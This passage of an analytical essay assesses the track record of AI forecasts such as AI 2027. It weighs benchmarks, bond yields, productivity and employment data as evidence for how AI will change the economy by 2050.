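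If algorithms become 30% more efficient each year, they are 3.7 times as efficient after five years. At 200% a year, they are 243 times as efficient. An error in one part of a calculation can therefore outweigh good forecasts of the others. Cotra's low estimate came mainly from one paper about a single image-recognition task. Readers of any long forecast can check how many independent measurements support the number that most affects the result.

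### How is "AI 2027" doing?

The most closely watched recent forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own research in 2027 and becomes superintelligent soon afterwards. *AI 2027* predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater effect over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. It gave 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, but many readers missed that its median was later, meaning that it gave better than even odds of arrival after 2027.

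*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that the scenario's measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, so changes expected to take a year had taken about 18 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both helped write the scenario, had raised the figure to about 75% by July. OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded the prediction for 2025, while its market value and its models' scores at fixing software bugs had lagged. Counting every prediction equally, instead of grouping them by type first, would have raised the February figure from 65% to 75%.

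An outside check broadly agreed with the forecasters' own grading, which matters because people who grade their own forecasts have an interest in the result. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* listed 53 predictions in April 2026. It counted 27 as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Another 13 were only beginning to come true, and the remaining nine could not be tested yet. One predicted event happened about a year early, when an Anthropic model found thousands of previously unknown security holes in software.

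The authors have revised their dates several times. They moved them later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose own forecasters had expected slower progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the return to earlier dates partly to faster progress in programming. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier. The largest recent revision came in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

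| Date of forecast | What AI would have to do | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Write code so well that a leading AI company would rather lose all its programmers than the AI | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Do research so well that a company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
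| November 2026 | The same | All the authors: likely in 2027 |

It's reasonable for forecasters to revise their forecasts when they learn something, but the last revision shows how fragile the dates are. Its main cause was an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. The forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%. They don't yet know what their model got wrong. METR would not be surprised if the total speedup were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times, so the next estimate could move the dates again.

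These grades mostly concern AI systems and the companies that build them. AI 2027's boldest claim about society, that AI's effect will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution within a decade, can't be graded until 2035. That claim could prove wrong even if AI surpasses human researchers in 2027 as predicted, because the economy could still change slowly.

### What does this record say about 2050?

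Forecasters who underestimated AI's abilities may have placed social change too late, even if they were right about how long an ability takes to spread through the economy. Suppose that takes 20 years from when the ability first appears. A forecaster who expects the ability in 2047 will expect its full effect around 2067, after the generation has ended. If the ability arrives in 2030 instead, its full effect should come around 2050.

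Revenue reflects social change more directly than test scores do, because customers pay only for what they expect to use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July. That equals only about a third of one percent of US output, and many of their customers are outside the US. The revenue is good evidence that adoption has been faster than expected, but it is a weak guide to how much work people will still do in 2050.

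Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. This is little evidence of skill, because anyone who predicted no change would have been just as accurate. It also does not show that they will be right about 2050, when AI will have had much more time to spread. However, among the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed, the median growth forecast for the late 2040s was only one percentage point higher if AI progress was rapid. Economists who accepted those numbers could be completely wrong about AI's abilities and still have to change their growth forecasts only slightly.

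The older forecasts can't settle whether those economists are right. The machines Simon predicted never arrived, and the 1964 committee mistook what was mostly a shortage of demand for a revolution. Their failures are evidence that people can misjudge machines, but not of what happens when machines can do most work. Keynes's forecast comes closest to a fair test because the wealth he predicted did arrive, though people used it differently from how he had imagined. That should make forecasters cautious about deducing how people will live from what machines can produce. But jobs were still available to people as they grew richer, and they might not be if AI becomes sufficiently capable.

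Forecasters have almost no record on permanent change. Tetlock and colleagues counted whether a border moved or a country declared itself a nuclear power, but didn't score forecasts of how long the change would last. The closest case in their study is nuclear war, which would also be an enormous change without a close precedent. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 25 years at 11%, and the non-experts put it at 18%. No such use occurred, so the experts scored better, though they would have scored worse if it had. For the hundred years to 2097, the two groups gave almost the same answers, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group was more accurate over 25 years barely helps in choosing between their forecasts for the century.

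## What can be learned before the date arrives?

People can start judging forecasts for 2050 now, more than 20 years before their date. They can score forecasts on nearer questions, check conditional forecasts whose conditions have come true, reward forecasters for predicting one another's answers, and look at the prices of long-term bonds. All four methods work better for judging forecasts of the size and speed of change than forecasts of its permanence.

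### Nearer questions

A question about an earlier date helps to judge long-range forecasts only if rival forecasters expect different answers to it. If both sides give an event a 90% chance, observers learn almost nothing about which side is right when it happens.

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. This happened in September 2026. It is strong evidence against the view that AI would stay weak at research, but much weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who think that hospitals and firms will take decades to adopt even very capable AI.

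The same panel forecast results on a test by METR, which measures how long a software task can be, in hours of a human expert's time, before a model's success rate drops below 80%. When the survey opened in April 2026, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

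The panel's long-range views have moved more slowly. Panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months. Their median forecast for when AI will outperform nearly all professionals at desk work was still 2050. They may be right to change so little if the remaining obstacles are unrelated to software tasks, but then forecasts about software tasks are a poor test of their views on 2050.

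Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are well calibrated on short, precise questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. Accuracy doesn't always carry over even between questions about the same year. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the forecasters who predicted AI's 2025 test scores well but its revenue badly also overestimated how much public attention AI would get.

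A forecasting question may also measure something other than what it seems to. The median forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. Epoch AI suggests that many respondents overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high scores, which might attract scrutiny. If so, those respondents were partly predicting what companies would publish.

### When the condition comes true

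A conditional forecast can be judged like any other once its condition comes true. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast growth, productivity and employment in 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. If experts judge at the end of 2030 that progress was rapid, the forecasts for that case will test the economists' views of AI's economic effects, separately from their views of how fast it would progress. Those who expected little growth in that case could not excuse missing a boom by saying that AI progressed faster than they expected.

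Timing complicates this test because the scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030, but not when it first could. If AI reached the rapid level in 2027, firms would have three years to use it before the measurement. If it got there in December 2030, they would have no time, and growth up to then should be about the same as without the breakthrough. Two economists could therefore give different forecasts because they imagined different dates.

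Many conditions also never come true, so this method will leave most of the survey's policy forecasts unscored.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend for questions about human extinction, produces a score within days. Organisers form two groups of skilled forecasters and reward each forecaster for predicting the other group's median answer. If the other group's members are trying to be accurate and have the same evidence, a forecaster's best guess at their median should be close to a careful estimate of the truth.

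Reciprocal scoring penalizes forecasters who are right when the others are wrong. Someone who has good reason to think an event is 60% likely, but knows that the other group will say 10%, would score best by answering 10%. A forecaster who had correctly said 2026 for the first Millennium Prize problem would have scored very badly against the AI researchers whose median answer was about 2054.

Using two kinds of forecasters doesn't help if both make the same mistake. Domain experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI's progress on three well-known tests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Each group could have predicted the other's answers quite well and still been wrong about AI's progress.

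Forecasts of other people's judgments are also easy to misread. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each 2030 scenario as the best match, and they expected about 22% to choose the rapid one. Someone who was certain of moderate progress, but thought that 22% of panellists would mistake it for rapid progress, would give that answer. So would someone who saw a 22% chance of progress so rapid that every panellist would agree on it. The organisers had treated such answers as probabilities of the scenarios, and they corrected their report after readers noticed, according to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

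### What do interest rates show?

Investors lose money if they are wrong about the future, so bond prices may reveal what they really expect. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argue that expecting either explosive growth or human extinction should raise long-term real interest rates, which are rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in 30 years have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Borrowers then have to offer more to attract savings. In a simple model,

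r = ρ + γg + h

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person, h is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 0.5%, γ is 2, g is 1% and h is zero, r is 2.5%. If people become certain of 5% growth, r rises to 10.5%. Greater uncertainty about growth lowers r, because people save more as a precaution.

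Few investors are certain of anything, and small probabilities have little effect on the rate. Suppose investors see a chance q that money paid in 30 years will be worth almost nothing to them, because everyone will be either dead or fabulously rich. This raises the yearly yield on a 30-year bond by

−ln(1 − q)/30

A 10% chance adds about 0.35 percentage points, which is easy to miss among ordinary bond market movements. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points.

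The yield on 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds rose from below zero at the end of 2021 to about 2.5% in 2025. It had already reached that level in late 2023, after central banks raised rates to fight inflation, so AI is not needed to explain the rise. If 2.5% is the normal rate, investors who saw a 50% chance of explosive growth or extinction would demand almost 5%. A yield still near 2.5% in late 2026 would mean that few investors confidently expect either, though most could still see a 10% chance. Investors could also be wrong, as most forecasters were about AI companies' revenue.

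*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. This is puzzling because yields should rise if a release makes investors expect faster growth or greater danger. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

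In the simplest model, a fall of this size means that each release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be odd if good news about AI made investors expect slower growth. Andrews and Farboodi discuss three other explanations. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, so that the households that buy safe bonds expect to have less. The gains may go to rich people who save much of the money. Or AI may improve the government's finances and so make its bonds safer. The data can't show which explanation is right.

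The effect also seems too large to be permanent. Thirty permanent declines of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered yields by about three points, yet 30-year yields were higher at the end of 2025 than in November 2022. Other news may have outweighed the effect, or it may have faded after the six weeks. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) further complicates the result by reporting that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of models that anyone can download.

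Even a clear rise in interest rates would not show whether AI will cause irreversible change. Rates could be high because investors expect great prosperity or because they expect extinction, and the yield on a 30-year bond contains no information about whether a change will last 100 years.

### Which of the 2030 scenarios is coming true?

The scenarios in the economists' survey are specific enough to compare with what AI could do by December 2026, four years before their deadline.

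In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and people still make almost all scientific breakthroughs. That description is already wrong for mathematics. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September 2026 and helped to prove another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. This fits the rapid scenario, in which AI shortens years of research to months or days. But that scenario also includes cancer cures designed for individual patients and new materials that transform energy storage. Success in mathematics may be weak evidence about medicine, because a cure has to be tested in trials, whereas a computer can check a proof.

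AI's progress in programming lies somewhere between the slow scenario, in which AI can complete about half of one-day freelance jobs, and the moderate one, in which it can complete almost all five-day jobs. By late 2026, AI systems often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but they were still well short of finishing almost all of them.

Robots are further behind. In the moderate scenario, a robot can enter any American home and load the dishwasher as quickly and reliably as most people. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success, but a production line is far more predictable than an unfamiliar kitchen. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested how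 well general-purpose models could control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

AI also has to match people's reliability. For *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right repeatedly and on close variants of the same question.

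Experts choosing today might well pick the moderate scenario, because AI has passed the slow scenario in research, although it still falls short of that scenario in some household tasks. Their choice would depend on how much weight they gave robotics. Karger and colleagues found that respondents who departed from the written scenarios usually expected the same pattern, with faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

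### What do the economic statistics show?

The table compares the economists' median forecasts for 2030 in each scenario with recent figures. Growth and output per hour are yearly averages for 2025 to 2029.

| Measure | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Recent figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.3% annual rate, third quarter of 2026 |
| Growth in output per hour | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% | 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 |
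| Labour share of business output | 55% | 54% | 52% | 55.5% in 2025 |
| Participation, age 16 and over | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% | 62% in February 2026 |

The 4.3% growth rate is high, but it covers only one quarter. If the other 19 quarters of the five years grew at an annual rate of 2%, the five-year average would be 2.1%. Axios linked the latest upward revision to both consumer spending and AI-driven investment (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026).

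That investment has added less to output than its size suggests. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. The effect is small because most of the money goes on imports. His estimate rises to about 0.6% when the effects of the stock market boom are included. An investment boom would raise GDP for a time even if the data centres later proved useless.

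Output per hour is a better measure of whether AI makes work more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour had grown by 2.1% in a year, which is close to the slow scenario and at the low end of the past two years' range. AI may have had little effect so far, or firms may be spending time on reorganisation that will raise productivity later, as in the productivity J-curve. Ordinary swings in demand also affect output per hour, so one year's figure can't show whether AI is making work more productive.

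Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The International Business Times reported that December that the share was on course to fall below half for a full year for the first time since records began in 1929. This measure is broader than the labour share in the table, so the two figures aren't comparable. AI could be moving income from workers to owners, but gross domestic income also includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment and taxes on imports, so employees' share can fall without any income moving from workers to profits. This would happen if firms bought more chips that they must replace every few years, or if the government raised tariffs.

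### Are young workers the first to lose?

Employment data are the most direct evidence of whether people are losing work to AI. The most striking result is still that of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found a 13% relative fall in employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Older workers in the same occupations were much less affected. This could be because AI takes over beginners' tasks first, but an ordinary slump could produce the same pattern, since firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone.

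Humlum and Vestergaard found that young people's employment in Denmark fell in a similar way whether or not their employers had adopted AI, which makes it less likely that the fall can be explained simply by AI. Other studies haven't settled the matter. Karger and colleagues report that Gimbel and colleagues found the overall mix of American occupations broadly stable in 2025. In a 2026 study, Davis found that employment in industries highly exposed to AI had lagged the rest of the economy since late 2022, but wages there had not fallen. If firms simply needed fewer workers, wages should eventually fall too, unless the workers who remain are more experienced or more productive.

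The timing of ChatGPT's release is a problem for all of these studies. It appeared in November 2022, when interest rates were rising quickly and technology companies were starting to reverse their pandemic hiring spree. Both changes hit many of the same jobs that AI can do. A useful test would be whether junior hiring recovers when borrowing is cheap and demand is strong. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey doesn't expect a recovery at the 15 largest technology companies, and forecasts that the share of new employees with at most a year of experience will stay near its current low through 2040. Some panellists named AI as a cause.

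Even a lasting fall in junior hiring would affect only a small part of the workforce at first. In November 2026, 80.7% of Americans aged 25 to 54 had a job, so there is no sign yet of people leaving work in large numbers.

### How much should new evidence change a forecast?

In the survey, economists gave the rapid scenario an average probability of 14%, or odds of 14 to 86. Suppose new evidence appears that is four times as likely if that scenario is coming true as if it is not. The odds would rise fourfold to 56 to 86, which is a probability of about 39%.

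The forecast for the economy changes much less. Economists' median growth forecast for the late 2040s was 2.5% overall and 3.5% in the rapid scenario. If we treat these medians as averages, expected growth without rapid progress must be

(2.5 − 0.14 × 3.5)/0.86 = 2.3%

With the new probability, expected growth is

0.39 × 3.5 + 0.61 × 2.3 = 2.8%

Evidence strong enough to almost triple the probability of rapid progress therefore adds only 0.3 percentage points to expected growth. Even certainty of rapid progress would raise expected growth only to 3.5%. By the same calculation, expected labour force participation in 2050 falls from 58.3% to 57.3%.

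Opinions about AI's economic effects make a larger difference, and that difference grows as rapid progress becomes more likely. In the rapid scenario, AI experts expected growth of 5.3%. Before the new evidence, adopting that figure would have raised the overall forecast only from 2.5% to about 2.75%. Someone who adopts it and accepts the new 39% probability of rapid progress should expect 3.5%.

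The factor of four is an assumption and is easy to exaggerate. The economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026, so the 14% already reflects anything they knew then. Two new results would multiply the odds by 16, and raise the probability to 72%, only if they were independent, and two proofs by closely related models are nearer to one piece of evidence than two.

GDP growth would rarely provide evidence this strong. Economists' forecasts for growth up to 2030 vary widely in the rapid scenario, with a standard deviation of about 2.0 percentage points, compared with 1.4 in the other two combined. If the forecasts follow bell curves, growth of 3.3%, the median for the rapid scenario, would be slightly more likely without rapid progress than with it. Growth would have to average just over 5% for five years to favour the rapid scenario by four to one. People will therefore learn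 whether progress is rapid much sooner from AI systems than from GDP, but the systems can't show whose economic forecasts are right.

### Which signals deserve the most weight?

Sarma and colleagues rate six signals about the arrival of advanced AI by how consistent and independent the evidence is. They rate trends in computing power, investment, and the general shift towards earlier forecasts as highly robust. They give a medium rating to the evidence on whether models keep improving as developers use more computing power and data, and a low rating to predictions of a specific year and forecasts of economic impact.

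The ratings don't measure how accurate a signal has been. Investment can be a robust sign that companies expect progress and still turn out to be a bubble. But the low rating for economic forecasts fits the calculation above, because experts agree least on its most important numbers.

They also list things to monitor, and some of the entries quickly became outdated. Early in 2026 they described AI as well below expert level on FrontierMath, but by September it had reached 94%. They suggest rethinking forecasts of slow progress once AI automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and the company used its own models to rate it, so an outside measurement would be more convincing.

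The next table lists developments that would help distinguish between the main views. Only the last one directly tests whether a change is permanent, and it requires somebody to try to reverse the change.

| Development to watch for | View it would support | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditors find that AI does more than half of AI research | AI will improve much faster | Speed |
| Hospitals and insurers put new models into routine use within months | Old technologies are a poor guide to how AI spreads | Speed |
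| Output per hour grows by more than 3% a year for several years | AI has large effects on the economy | Size |
| 30-year real interest rates approach 5% without a rise in government borrowing | Investors expect explosive growth or catastrophe | Size |
| Participation at ages 25 to 54 falls for years while output grows | Displaced workers are not finding other work | Size |
| Employees' share of income stays low after the building boom ends | AI, more than the boom, has moved income to owners | Size, and weakly permanence |
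| Governments or firms try hard to restore human work and fail | The change is practically irreversible | Permanence |
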